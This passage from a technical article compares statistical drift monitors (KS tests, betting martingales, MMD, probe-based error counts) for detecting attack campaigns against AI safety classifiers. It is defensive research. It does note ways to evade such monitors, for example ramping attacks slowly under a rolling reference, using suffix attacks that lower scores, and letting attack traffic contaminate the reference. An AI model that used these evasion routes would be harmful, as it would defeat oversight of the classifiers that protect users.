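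A harmless change in the mix of prompts creates a gap between score distributions, just as an attack in part of the traffic does. Suppose fiction makes up 5% of prompts at noon and 15% in the evening, and its scores have a KS distance of 0.6 from those of other traffic. Because fiction's share rises by 10 percentage points, the KS distance between noon and evening scores is 10% of 0.6, or 0.06. With a window of 100 and a threshold of 0.187, a gap of this size near the middle of the distribution roughly triples the chance of a false alarm per comparison, which is similar to the effect of an unlucky reference sample. A gap of 0.10 raises the chance about twentyfold, from 0.2% to 4%.

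Longer windows make the problem worse, because they reduce sampling noise but not real variation in the traffic. The busy service described earlier, with 10,000 scores in its window and a threshold of 0.037, would raise an alarm every evening if its reference came from noon traffic.

### Leong's test with mixed traffic

Leong measured the false alarms that ordinary variation in traffic causes, using DeBERTa and harmless prompts from five sources. Before running the test, Leong removed every prompt that DeBERTa scored above 0.5, which left 3,768 prompts.

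| Source | Planned share | Prompts kept | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | 40% | 1,971 | 52.3% |
| OpenAssistant (chatbot conversations) | 20% | 950 | 25.2% |
| Multi-turn conversations | 10% | 491 | 13.0% |
| Creative writing | 15% | 282 | 7.5% |
| Code | 15% | 74 | 2.0% |

The KS monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% on uniform traffic to 23.4% on mixed traffic. After Leong recalibrated the threshold on representative traffic, the rate fell to 2.6%.

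Leong identifies creative writing as the main cause. DeBERTa scored 62% of the creative prompts above 0.5, so the filter removed them, but the remaining scores were still unusual enough to affect the KS statistic. An operator can't filter live traffic this way. If creative writing made up 15% of live prompts, about 9% of traffic would be creative prompts scoring above 0.5, and the false-alarm rate would probably be higher than 23.4%.

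The test covered one classifier and used fewer than the 5,000 prompts Leong had planned. Only 74 of the prompts were code, so the test shows little about services that programmers use heavily.

Recalibration can make the monitor less sensitive. If the operator keeps the old reference, the threshold has to rise enough to cover the harmless gap between that reference and ordinary traffic, which also raises the smallest detectable shift. Drawing a new reference from the same mixture as the window avoids this because the two then have the same distribution. The threshold can stay about where it was, provided the scores are independent and the mixture is stable.

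Leong also ran CUSUM on mixed traffic and got contradictory results. In the run that produced the KS figures above, CUSUM's false-alarm rate rose to 100%. In another run of nominally the same experiment, it rose only from 6.1% to 6.6%. Leong did not reconcile the two results and makes no claim about how well CUSUM works on mixed traffic.

One possible explanation is that CUSUM's false-alarm rate rises sharply once the mean harmless score passes a threshold. With an allowance of 0.5 and DeBERTa's standard deviation of 0.087, the running total drifts upwards when that mean is more than 0.044 above its old value. Nearly every long stream then ends in a false alarm, though the rate may hardly change if the increase is well below 0.044. A modest difference between the two set-ups could therefore have a large effect. CUSUM's good results in the earlier simulation justify testing it on real traffic,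 but they don't justify relying on it until this question is settled.

### False alarms in a study of tabular data

*When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) compared five drift detectors on Adult Income, a public dataset of about 30,000 census records with 14 features such as age and occupation. Each simulated run lasted 30 days, and every day the detectors compared one new batch of 50 to 500 records with a fixed reference.

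KS and MMD were two of the detectors. The other three were:

- the population stability index (PSI), which sorts values into ten bins and adds up the differences between the bins' shares
- least-squares density difference (LSDD), which estimates the difference between two probability densities directly
- adversarial validation, which trains a classifier to tell new records from reference records and raises an alarm if its ROC-AUC reaches 0.6

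Singh measured false alarms by drawing the daily batches at random from the reference distribution and counting the days with an alarm. To measure detection, Singh gradually raised the ages in the data over ten days, by 5 to 20 years in total, and recorded the share of those days with an alarm and the time to the first one. Every figure below is an average over five random seeds.

| Detector | False-alarm days in 30, batches of 50 | Batches of 100 | Batches of 200 | Drift days detected, 5-year shift | Drift days detected, 20-year shift | Days to first alarm, 20-year shift |
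|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 30% | 90% | 2.0 |
| PSI | 30.0 | 29.0 | 1.6 | 40% | 84% | 2.6 |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 8% | 74% | 3.6 |
| Adversarial validation | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0% | 46% | 6.4 |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0% | 0% | none |

KS had the best overall balance, with false alarms on 11 of 1,500 simulated days across all ten batch sizes. PSI did badly on small batches because Singh used the usual fixed threshold of 0.2 at every size. With ten bins and no drift, PSI averages about 9 divided by the batch size, or 0.18 for a batch of 50, so chance alone often pushes it above 0.2 on at least one of the 14 features.

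The KS false-alarm rate looks too low for the stated method. Fourteen independent tests at the 5% level would produce an alarm on about 15 of 30 days. Ties in the categorical features would reduce this, but probably not to 0.2. Singh's results with a Bonferroni correction are identical to the uncorrected ones for KS, MMD and LSDD. Singh used Alibi Detect, whose KS detector can apply this correction, so the software may have corrected the KS tests in both cases. Either way, the tables don't support Singh's conclusion that the correction greatly reduces false alarms. Singh also gives the corrected level as 0.007, although 0.05 divided by 14 is 0.0036.

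PSI's false alarms on small batches confirm that a threshold must suit the sample size. The low KS false-alarm rate doesn't carry over to a stream of prompts, because Singh tested one separate batch a day, whereas a sliding-window monitor makes a comparison after every input. Singh also drew the batches at random from the reference distribution, so the experiment measured only alarms due to chance, not those caused by ordinary changes in traffic such as an evening surge in fiction. MMD's failure may not carry over either, since Singh changed one of 14 features and used default settings.

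### When neighbouring inputs resemble each other

Even if the overall mix never changes, clusters of similar prompts can cause extra false alarms. Someone writing a horror story may send twenty prompts in a row that all score around 0.2. A window of 100 prompts made up of five such conversations contains much less information than 100 prompts from different people.

Statisticians measure this with the lag-1 autocorrelation, ρ, which is the correlation between each score and the next. In the simplest model, called first-order autocorrelation, scores k places apart have a correlation of ρ^k. Adding up these correlations multiplies the variance of an average by about (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ). For estimating a mean, 100 inputs therefore carry as much information as

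100 × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

independent ones, which is 33 when ρ is 0.5.

This formula is only a rough guide for the KS test. Lanzante (2021), in *Testing for differences between two distributions in the presence of serial correlation*, compared three versions of the two-sample test on simulated climate data. The first ignored the correlation, the second used the formula to reduce the sample sizes, and the third took its critical values from simulations of correlated data. Treating the third as correct, Lanzante found that the first gave false positives in about 30% to 50% of comparisons when the correlation was high, while the second missed 5% to 10% of the differences that the third found. On daily temperatures from New York's Central Park, the error rates were about 25% for the first version and 15% for the second.

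The formula overcorrects partly because D depends on whether each score is above or below a given value, and these yes-or-no outcomes are less correlated than the scores themselves. For normally distributed data with ρ = 0.5, the outcomes at the median have a lag-1 correlation of only 0.33, so 100 inputs are equivalent to about 43 independent ones, rather than the 33 the formula gives. Correlation still raises the false-alarm rate far above the nominal level. For a window of 100 and an independent reference of 500, a single comparison at the 5% level would have a false-alarm rate of roughly one third with 43 effective inputs, or one half with 33.

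Correlation between observations can raise a KS test's false-positive rate as well as reduce its power. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) applies a KS test to a language model's uncertainty at each successive token. It reports a median ρ of 0.061 across 18,705 generated texts, but a correlation stronger than 0.3 in either direction in 15.8% of them. It argues that correlation only reduces the test's power, and that the test still controls false positives because it is distribution-free. But a distribution-free test, which works whatever the shape of the distribution, still assumes that the observations are independent. At ρ = 0.3, a 5% test would have a false-positive rate of very roughly 20%.

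How much this matters for a safety monitor depends on traffic volume. At a million inputs a day, a window of 100 covers about nine seconds. Most people can't send two prompts in that time, so neighbouring inputs nearly always come from different conversations. The main exception is automated scripts that send many prompts per second. At a thousand inputs a day, the same window covers more than two hours and may contain several whole conversations. The busier service has the same problem with a window of 10,000, which covers about 14 minutes.

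### Sampling across conversations

Leong advises operators to sample across independent sessions when traffic is strongly correlated. A simple way is to pass the monitor one randomly chosen turn from each conversation. Always choosing the first turn would miss attacks that begin harmlessly and build up over several messages.

Sampling one score per conversation slows detection. If conversations average five turns, a window of 100 sampled scores covers about 500 inputs, so the monitor needs about five times as much traffic to collect the same number of shifted scores. The loss in detection speed is smaller than this ratio suggests, because the discarded turns carried little independent information.

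Sampling may not remove all the dependence either. A news event can prompt thousands of people to ask similar questions within an hour, and one person can open many conversations. Thinning, which keeps only every k-th observation, has similar limits. *Instability and Information* (2015) found that correlation made KS p-values too low in comparisons of two simulated time series, and that thinning corrected them only slowly. With a fixed amount of thinning, the p-values fell further as the samples grew.

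### Null streams from real traffic

A more direct remedy is to calibrate the threshold on null streams with the same dependence as live traffic. The operator cuts contiguous blocks from the logs, keeps the inputs in their original order, and runs the usual calibration on them. Shuffling the scores first would break up the conversations and make the threshold too low.

Statisticians also use blocks to resample correlated data. In *Nonparametric Block Bootstrap Kolmogorov-Smirnov Goodness-of-Fit Test*, Chandy, Schifano and colleagues (2025) join randomly chosen blocks of consecutive observations into artificial series, which preserves the dependence within each block without requiring a model of it. Their test compares one sample with a theoretical family of distributions, so it doesn't apply directly to the monitor. They use a common rule that sets the block length to the cube root of the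 sample size, or about five observations for a sample of 100, but note that the best length depends on the strength of the correlation. Five inputs would be too few to hold a long conversation. A monitor's blocks should be at least as long as its null streams, so that each stream can come from a single block.

The blocks also need to cover the daily and weekly cycles. A busy service can cut 2,000 blocks of 500 inputs from a single Tuesday, but none of them would show Sunday traffic. Four weeks of logs would provide 56,000 blocks but only four Sundays, so having many blocks doesn't mean the operator knows the weekly pattern well. A quiet service can have too few blocks. At a thousand inputs a day, it collects two blocks a day and needs 25 days for even the 50 streams that Leong used.

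The reference should cover the same period. On the busy service, 500 consecutive inputs arrive in 43 seconds, so a reference built from them would describe only one moment. Drawing the 500 scores at random from several weeks averages over the cycles. If fiction ranges from 5% to 15% of traffic and averages 10%, the largest harmless gap in the earlier example falls from 0.06 to 0.03.

An operator with plenty of data could keep a separate reference for each period of the week and compare, for example, each Saturday evening with earlier Saturday evenings. This removes most of the regular variation and allows a lower threshold, but it requires more stored scores and a separate calibration for each period.

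Real logs may also contain attacks. If the operator treats attack traffic as normal, the threshold rises and the monitor may miss the next attack of the same kind. Labelling a sample from the blocks with the largest D is a sensible precaution, since those blocks determine the threshold.

### Frozen and renewed references

Even a reference that covers every cycle will become outdated as people find new uses for the application. For long deployments, Leong recommends replacing the frozen reference with a rolling one, which the system keeps updating with more recent scores. Leong does not report an experiment comparing the two under slow drift.

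Suppose a new kind of prompt grows by half a percentage point of traffic a day for 60 days, reaching 30%, and its scores have a KS distance of 0.9 from those of the other traffic. With a frozen reference, the average D rises by 0.0045 a day, passes a threshold of 0.187 after about six weeks, and settles at 0.27.

If the new prompts are harmless, the false alarm continues until someone intervenes. It also hides later problems, because the KS statistic D is already above the threshold when the next shift begins. A second shift that moves scores the other way could reduce D and look like a recovery.

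Now suppose the system rebuilds the reference every day from the previous seven days. The reference scores are on average about four days old, so the new prompts are only about two percentage points more common in the window than in the reference. The gap is 0.018, less than half of even the busy service's threshold of 0.037. The monitor raises no alarm, which is correct if the prompts are harmless, but if they are harmful, it has missed a change that now affects 30% of traffic. An attacker who knows about the rolling reference could exploit this by increasing the volume slowly. A sudden attack would trigger an alarm, but the alarm would stop within about a week as the attack's scores filled the reference. KSWIN has the same weakness on a shorter timescale.

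The scores are identical in the harmless and harmful cases, so the operator needs correct labels to tell them apart, whatever the schedule for updating the reference. A safer policy is to freeze the reference and renew it only after people, or a stronger model acting as a judge, have labelled a sample of recent traffic and found that the classifier still works.

The two cumulative curves show which range of scores has become more common. Since harmful inputs are rare, the operator should take most of the sample from that range. If 300 randomly chosen inputs from it contain no errors, the classifier's error rate there is probably below 1% (the upper limit of a 95% interval). The sample should also include some inputs with other scores, especially low ones, where missed harms are most likely.

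If the classifier passes the check, the operator collects a new reference across the full weekly cycle and recalibrates the threshold on recent null streams. Keeping the old references is also worthwhile, because the change at each renewal may look small, and comparing the newest reference with the first shows how far the scores have moved in total. With 500 scores in each reference, only a gap above about 0.086 would be significant at the 5% level, so storing larger samples makes it possible to detect smaller shifts.

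## Other tests and other signals

A KS monitor's false-alarm rate is calibrated for one stream length and does not hold for others. Betting tests are designed to limit false alarms over a stream of any length. A KS alarm also shows only that the classifier's scores have changed, which does not mean it is making more mistakes. Several other methods monitor an estimate of the classifier's errors instead.

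### Evidence as wealth

A betting test starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets against the claim that nothing has changed. Each new score multiplies the stake by a factor above or below 1. The odds are fair, so while the traffic is normal, the factor averages 1 and no betting strategy makes money on average. If the traffic has changed, well-chosen bets make the stake grow.

By Ville's inequality, if wealth starts at 1, never becomes negative and does not grow on average, the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. A monitor that raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one, however many inputs it processes. Making the odds fair is difficult because it requires knowing what normal scores look like.

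### The scan martingale

A martingale is a process whose expected next value equals its current value, such as a gambler's wealth in a fair game. Leong tested one that doesn't need a separate threshold for each classifier. For each new score, the program computes a p-value, which is roughly twice the share of reference scores at least as extreme in the same direction. A score in the middle of the reference has a p-value near 1. With 500 reference scores, a score above all of them has a p-value of 2/501, or 0.004, the lowest possible. The logarithm of the wealth W then changes as follows:

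log W_t = log W_{t−1} + log κ + (κ − 1) log p_t

The constant κ, between 0 and 1, controls how heavily the bets favour extreme scores. Leong used 0.3.

| p-value of the new score | Change in log-wealth |
|---|---|
| 1 | −1.20 |
| 0.5 | −0.72 |
| 0.18 | 0 |
| 0.1 | +0.41 |
| 0.02 | +1.53 |
| 0.004 | +2.66 |

*Calculated for κ = 0.3*

A normal input lowers log-wealth by 0.50 on average. After 1,000 normal inputs, a single bet would be down by about 500, and recovering would take almost 190 inputs even if they all had the most extreme scores. The program therefore starts a new bet with a stake of 1 at every input and keeps the latest 50. It raises an alarm when the log-wealth of any of these bets passes log(50/α), which is 6.91 for α = 0.05. Three of the most extreme scores in a row add 7.99, which is enough to raise an alarm.

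When only some inputs are shifted, the normal inputs between them reduce the wealth. If every shifted input scores above the whole reference, a bet gains about 3.17π − 0.50 per input, where π is the mixing rate. Gaining 6.91 within 50 inputs therefore requires a π of about 20%, close to the 21% floor calculated earlier for the KS monitor. On streams of paraphrases scored by DeBERTa, the scan martingale detected 60% of shifts at 15% mixing and 93% at 20%. These detection rates are only slightly higher than the best KS results on the same test, and Leong used just 30 streams at each mixing rate.

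It did much worse on the two decoder classifiers.

| Final mixing rate | Llama Guard 3, scan martingale | Llama Guard 3, KS | ShieldGemma, scan martingale | ShieldGemma, KS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0% | 73% | 7% | 67% |
| 20% | 13% | 97% | 30% | 100% |
| 30% | 57% | 100% | 77% | 100% |

*Share of streams in which each test detected the shift*

The decoders' normal scores include more high values, which probably explains the difference. Suppose 5% of the reference scores are higher than a typical shifted score. That shifted score then has a p-value of about 0.1 and adds only 0.41, so it takes 17 such scores in a row to raise the alarm. The high reference scores barely affect the KS statistic, because the two distributions are still 0.95 apart.

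Raising κ helps with weak evidence. At κ = 0.5, a normal input lowers a bet by only 0.19 on average, but the most extreme score raises it by 2.07 instead of 2.66, so an alarm requires four such scores in a row. The scan martingale also detected fewer shifts than KS on DeBERTa when Leong used artificial shifted scores, with 40% detected at 15% mixing compared with 83% for KS. Leong claims only that the scan martingale is simpler to calibrate, not that it detects shifts better.

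### Why its guarantee runs out

The scan martingale raised false alarms on 0% to 1% of 200 null streams per classifier, compared with 2.0% to 9.5% for KS. However, Leong built those streams by resampling the 500 reference scores, so no score could fall outside the reference range. On the usual definition of the p-value, the lowest possible value is then 4/501, which adds 2.18. Three of these total 6.53, just short of the threshold. In live traffic, about one normal score in 250 would fall outside the reference range and add the full 2.66, so the measured rates are probably too low.

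The threshold of log(50/α) divides the 5% false-alarm rate among 50 bets, so Ville's inequality limits each bet's chance of a false alarm to 0.1%. But a stream of 500 inputs starts 500 bets, which raises the limit for the whole stream to 50%, and for a stream of 1,000 inputs the inequality gives no useful limit.

A guarantee about the average run length is more useful here. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) cites a result by Lorden for monitors that start a new test at every step. If each test has at most a probability δ of ever raising a false alarm, the average run length is at least 1/δ. For the scan martingale, δ is 0.001, so the average is guaranteed to be at least 1,000 inputs, or about a minute and a half for a service with a million inputs a day.

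The true average may be much longer, but an operator who wants a guarantee can raise the threshold. Limiting that service to one false alarm a month requires a δ of one in 30 million, which puts the threshold at 17.2. It would then take seven of the most extreme scores in a row to raise an alarm, instead of three, and the lowest mixing rate the test can reliably detect would rise from about 20% to 27%.

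This calculation assumes that the odds are fair at every input, which Leong does not prove for cases where the program reuses the same reference. A reference with too few high scores would give the bets a small but permanent edge.

A simpler error, computing p-values from the wrong tail, can make the test useless. In the CUSUM simulation, Leong also tried using only the lower tail. Because the harmful prompts raised the scores, this version did not reach 80% detection at any mixing rate tested, up to 30%.

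### Betting on the mean score

Leong's other betting test keeps one bet running from the start and checks whether the mean score has moved from its normal value μ₀:

W_t = W_{t−1} × (1 + λ_t (s_t − μ₀))

Here s_t is the newest score and λ_t is the size of the bet. If the true mean is μ₀, the factor in brackets averages 1. The test raises an alarm when W reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05.

Suppose that normal scores average 0.02 and shifted prompts score 0.87. With λ = 1, each shifted prompt multiplies the wealth by 1.85, and five in a row are enough for a detection. With λ = 0.1, it takes 37. The program adapts λ to earlier scores, but it must set λ before the next score arrives, because a bet chosen after seeing the score could increase the wealth even without a shift. An earlier version of Leong's code broke this rule. Correcting the code changed the detection delays but not the number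 of detections.

In an experiment with four classifiers, three kinds of shift and ten random seeds, the test detected the shift in all 120 streams and raised no false alarms on 40 null streams. Forty streams are too few to distinguish a false-alarm rate of zero from one of 5%, since the 95% confidence interval extends to 8.8%. Leong also computed μ₀ from the same 500 scores that filled the null streams, so the estimated mean was exactly right for those streams.

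An operator would have to estimate μ₀ from past traffic. In Leong's simulation of 500-input streams, the false-alarm rate was 0.0% to 0.8% with the true mean, 1.0% to 4.5% with a mean estimated from 500 scores, and 0.2% to 2.2% with one estimated from 2,000.

Longer streams would make the problem worse, because a test that accumulates evidence without limit will eventually detect the error in its reference. With well-chosen bets and a typical error in a mean of 500 scores, log-wealth grows by roughly 0.001 per input and would reach log 20 after about 3,000 inputs, or four minutes on the busy service. The guarantee over any length of time therefore has little practical value unless the operator allows for uncertainty in μ₀.

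Leong gave the KS and betting tests the same 500 scores. Over the 120 streams with sudden shifts, the mean delay was 27.5 inputs for KS and 35.7 for the betting test. KS was faster in 8 of the 12 combinations of classifier and shift, and at every mixing rate when the onset was gradual. In an earlier version of the paper, the betting test had a mean computed from 500 scores while the KS monitor had a reference of only 100, and the betting test seemed better at detecting weak shifts. That advantage disappeared when both tests had the same 500 scores.

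| Final mixing rate | Mean delay, KS | Mean delay, betting test |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 71.5 | 122.6 |
| 50% | 60.9 | 83.9 |
| 100% | 45.1 | 54.2 |

*DeBERTa with paraphrases, both tests using the same 500 reference scores*

Leong withdrew the original claim. The new comparison is also limited, because neither test's false-alarm rate was estimated from independent streams, and gradual onsets were tested on only one classifier and one kind of text. It still gives no reason to replace the KS test with this betting test.

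### Comparing embeddings with MMD

Every test so far uses only the scores, so none can detect new prompts that score like normal ones. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can compare the classifier's embeddings instead. It starts from a measure of similarity between two embeddings x and y:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

The similarity is 1 for identical embeddings and close to 0 for distant ones, and the constant σ sets what counts as distant. The statistic combines three averages:

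MMD² = (average similarity within the window) + (average similarity within the reference) − 2 × (average similarity between the two)

If both sets come from the same source, the three averages are about equal and MMD² is near 0. If the averages are 0.6 within the window, 0.5 within the reference and 0.3 between them, MMD² is 0.5. To set the threshold, Leong's program randomly split reference embeddings 1,000 times and took the 95th percentile of the resulting MMD² values.

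MMD detected the shift in all 120 test streams. The delay was always 100 inputs because the program compared only complete windows of 100 that began at the onset. The KS monitor can raise an alarm before its window is full of shifted scores, so the two tests' delays are not comparable. The MMD result shows only that 100 entirely shifted embeddings differ detectably from normal ones.

Across 30 null windows per classifier, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation each had one false alarm (3.3%), ShieldGemma had none and Llama Guard 3 had three (10%). Five in 120 is about what a test at the 5% level should produce, and the differences between classifiers could easily be chance. These rates are for single comparisons, so a sliding window would need a higher threshold, as with KS.

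MMD would be most valuable for attacks that lower a classifier's score, such as the suffix attacks on DeBERTa that the KS monitor almost always missed. A separate experiment by Leong gives indirect evidence that embeddings would reveal these attacks. Leong trained a logistic regression to distinguish DeBERTa's embeddings of suffix attacks from its embeddings of normal prompts, and it separated them almost perfectly. There was no such separation between two random halves of the normal prompts.

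Embeddings also reflect topic, style and length, so MMD will probably respond to harmless changes more often than a test on scores does. It is not always more sensitive, since it failed on Singh's census data, where a single feature changed. It also requires access to the classifier's internal state, which companies that rent a classifier through an online service usually don't have.

### Counting likely misjudgements

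Sandoval and Topcu use the classifier's internal state to estimate the probability that each verdict is correct. They train two small logistic regressions, known as probes, on labelled examples. One probe covers inputs the classifier judged safe, where the only possible mistake is a missed harm, and the other covers inputs it judged unsafe, where the only possible mistake is a needless block.

A classifier's internal state contains information that its score does not. On one dataset, probes that used the internal state caught 34.6% of the harmful items that Llama Guard 3 had missed. Probes that used only the score caught 9.9%, because most of the missed items had confident "safe" scores.

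The monitor counts two kinds of event for each of the two verdicts: items whose probability of being correct is below 0.5, which are likely misjudgements, and items whose probability is below 0.95. It checks whether any of these four event rates has risen. Each counter keeps a running total that rises with every event, falls slightly with every other item and never drops below zero, much like a CUSUM. Suppose the normal rate is 6% and the operator wants to detect a rise to 9%. Each event then adds log(0.09/0.06), or 0.41, and every other item subtracts log(0.94/0.91), or 0.03. The total tends to grow once the rate passes about 7.4%.

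Sandoval and Topcu tested this on WildGuardMix items classified by Llama Guard 3. They excluded ten harm categories from the probes' training and used each as an attack campaign. After 2,000 normal items, the share of campaign items rose steadily from zero to 30% over the next 19,000 items. They ran each campaign with ten random seeds.

The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, at a median attack rate of 11.5%. By that point, about 7,300 items had arrived since the campaign began, of which about 420 belonged to the campaign. The median attack rate at the alarm ranged from 6.3% to 15.8% across individual categories. The classifier missed 10.5% to 40.9% of campaign items, depending on the campaign, so at the overall median attack rate, missed harms from the campaign would make up roughly 1% to 5% of traffic.

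Every first alarm came from the counters for "safe" verdicts, which correctly indicated that the classifier was missing harmful items. To test the opposite case, Sandoval and Topcu built two artificial campaigns from harmless items that the classifier blocked. The monitor detected both in all ten runs, at a median attack rate of 5.7%, and every first alarm came from the counters for "unsafe" verdicts. Unlike these counters, a KS alarm does not indicate whether the classifier is missing harmful items or blocking harmless ones.

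The probes can also fail, because they are trained on past traffic and a new attack may cause errors in both the classifier and the probe. The monitor also depends on a clean reference. In another experiment, Sandoval and Topcu ran five sequences of campaigns, adding each campaign to the reference after updating the probes. In two of the sequences, the last campaign raised no alarm. Attack material already made up 43% of the reference in one and 54% in the other.

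### A matched comparison with KS

Sandoval and Topcu also ran a KS test on the classifier's scores and a monitor based on average thresholded confidence (ATC), which estimates accuracy on unlabelled data. ATC first uses labelled data to set a confidence threshold so that the share of items below it equals the classifier's error rate. The share of new items below that threshold is its estimate of the current error rate. Sandoval and Topcu counted those items with the same running total they used for their own events.

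All the thresholds were set to keep the false-alarm rate at or below 30% per stream, which is generous for a stream of 19,000 items but far too high for a busy service.

| Monitor | Campaigns detected | Median attack rate at first alarm | Middle half of runs | Null streams with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely misjudgements | 100 of 100 | 11.5% | 9.4% to 13.7% | 14 of 90 |
| KS on scores | 100 of 100 | 13.4% | 13.4% to 17.4% | 0 of 90 |
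| ATC | not reported | not reported | not reported | 90 of 90 |

The KS test was about 1,200 items slower at the median, but it raised no false alarms, while the misjudgement counts raised them on 16% of streams. A lower KS threshold would have used more of the false-alarm allowance and raised alarms earlier. The median and lower quartile for KS are both 13.4%, which suggests that the test ran only at widely spaced points and that some of the delay came from waiting for the next one. So the comparison doesn't show that either signal is faster at the same false-alarm rate, but a plain KS test did detect all the campaigns at a similar stage without labels or access to the internal state.

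The 90 null streams are also reshuffled versions of one stream, so they contain less information than 90 independent ones.

ATC failed because the share of low-confidence items in normal traffic was slightly higher in the null streams (7.3%) than in the calibration data (6.1%). Across 19,000 items, this 1.2-point difference is about seven times what chance would typically produce, and a running total is certain to detect it. With a stricter allowance of 5%, the same calibration method gave a higher threshold, and ATC raised false alarms on only 8 of the 90 streams. The experiment is therefore better evidence about calibration than about the quality of ATC's accuracy estimates.

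The KS test avoided this problem because it is insensitive to small changes, which is also why it misses weak attacks. A difference of 1.2 points adds about 0.01 to the gap between the curves, however long it lasts. A test that accumulates evidence can pick up a small change if it lasts, but cannot distinguish a harmless one from a harmful one.

### Testing for harmful shift with labels

With correct labels, an operator can test directly whether the classifier has become worse. Podkopaev and Ramdas do this for any bounded measure of loss, of which the simplest is the error rate:

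1. Use labelled data from normal traffic to calculate an upper confidence limit on the original error rate.
2. Choose a tolerance, which is the largest increase that doesn't matter.
3. As new labels arrive, update a lower confidence limit on the current error rate.
4. Raise an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit plus the tolerance.

Podkopaev and Ramdas use a confidence sequence, a series of limits that all hold at once with a stated probability, whereas an ordinary confidence limit is valid for one sample size fixed in advance. If each of the two limits has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. This holds even if the traffic keeps changing, as long as the labelled inputs are independent. Labels can arrive late or in batches.

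Suppose a classifier's measured error rate is 5%, with an upper limit of 7.5%. Podkopaev and Ramdas obtained a margin of about that size, 2.5 points, from 1,000 labelled examples in a simulation. With a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm is triggered when the lower limit on the current error rate passes 12.5%. If the true rate jumps to 20% at the start, an ordinary one-off lower limit would typically pass 12.5% after about 110 labels, and a confidence sequence would need more.

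In experiments on images, the test separated harmful changes from harmless ones. A network trained on clean handwritten digits was given digits that were motion-blurred, had a zigzag drawn over them, or were moved to a different position. Only moving the digits consistently raised the error rate by more than the tolerance of 10 points, although to a person it looks like the mildest of the three changes. In a similar experiment with photographs and three levels of fog, only the thickest fog was consistently harmful.

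The method is harder to use for safety classifiers because it needs labelled inputs and averages the error rate over all of them since monitoring began. Good early results therefore hide later problems. If the error rate is 5% over the first 10,000 labelled inputs and then jumps to 20%, the average reaches only 12.5% after another 10,000. Starting a new test at regular intervals avoids this, but each test then needs a much smaller chance of a false alarm.

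The overall error rate also barely reflects failures on rare harms. If one input in a thousand is harmful, a classifier that began to miss every harmful input would raise its error rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. An operator would have to find and label enough harmful inputs to track the share that the classifier misses.

### Testing for harmful shift without labels

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) adapts this test for use when no new labels arrive. The method trains a second model to predict the size of the first model's error on each input. These predictions are often poor, so the method uses them only to flag the inputs most likely to have large errors. It uses labelled data from normal traffic to choose the cut-off that catches the most large errors while keeping the share of wrong flags below 20%.

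The monitor then tracks the share of inputs the second model flags and subtracts the share it wrongly flagged in normal traffic. Suppose the classifier misjudges 12% of normal inputs, and the second model flags 10% of normal inputs, 8% correctly and 2% wrongly. If the second model later flags 25% of inputs, the classifier should be misjudging at least 23% (25% minus 2%). That is well above 17%, the original 12% plus a tolerance of 5 points. The real calculation also subtracts margins for sampling error.

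The limit on false alarms holds for streams of any length, but it assumes that the share of all traffic the second model wrongly flags as mistakes does not rise above its original level. Nobody can check this assumption without labels. A wave of harmless fiction could easily break it if the second model expects mistakes on fiction but the classifier handles the new stories correctly.

Amoukou and colleagues tested the flags on four datasets, covering house prices, bicycle hire, credit and health records. They removed particular groups from the training data so that the first model would perform badly on them, then gradually put those groups back. The error predictions were weak, explaining less than 30% of the variation in error, but the flags worked fairly well. The share of wrong flags on the new data was nearly always below 25%, though it sometimes reached 40%. The flags caught between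 40% and 90% of the large errors.

These failures were predictable because each came from a group missing from the training data. An attacker who searches for prompts that fool a safety classifier may find ones that the second model also rates as easy. The limit on false alarms would still hold, but the monitor would miss the attack.

WATCH, a 2025 method by Prinster and colleagues, provides an alarm that is valid over any length of time and adjusts to harmless changes. Leong describes it as a weighted version of the conformal martingale, the same family as the scan martingale. It gives reference inputs more weight when similar inputs have become more common, so a change in the mix of traffic need not raise an alarm. This depends on estimating the weights well. Leong did not test WATCH, but an attempt to estimate weights of this kind from embeddings failed for three of the four safety classifiers.

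The table compares what the methods require and what they offer.

| Method | What it needs | What it detects | Limit on false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS, sliding window | Scores, a reference, null streams | Any change in the score distribution | A calibrated rate for one stream length |
| Scan martingale | Scores, a reference | Clusters of unusually high or low scores | 5% over 50 inputs, if the p-values are valid |
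| Betting test | Scores, the normal mean | A change in the mean score | Any stream length, if the normal mean is exact |
| MMD | Embeddings, a reference | Any change in the embeddings | 5% for a single comparison |
| Misjudgement counts (Sandoval and Topcu) | Internal state, labelled examples, null streams | More verdicts that are probably wrong | A calibrated rate for one stream length |
| ATC | Scores, labelled examples | A fall in estimated accuracy | None without a separate test |
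| Harmful shift with labels (Podkopaev and Ramdas) | Labels for new traffic | A rise in measured error beyond a tolerance | Any stream length, if labelled inputs are independent |
| Harmful shift without labels (Amoukou and colleagues) | Labelled examples, a model that predicts errors | A rise in estimated error beyond a tolerance | Any stream length, if wrong flags do not become more common |
| WATCH | A reference, weights estimated from new traffic | Changes that reweighting cannot explain | Any stream length, under its assumptions |

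## What an alarm shows and what to do next

A KS alarm might lead an operator to any of three conclusions:

- the distribution of scores has changed
- the distribution of inputs has changed
- the classifier has become less accurate

An alarm directly shows only that the scores have changed, and even that could be chance. The operator must also rule out a change in the classifier or the software around it before concluding that the inputs have changed. Checking whether the classifier has become less accurate takes correct labels, which the KS statistic doesn't use. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines a harmful shift as one that raises a model's expected loss too far above its level on normal data, and calculating a loss also takes correct labels.

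### Alarms without harm and harm without alarms

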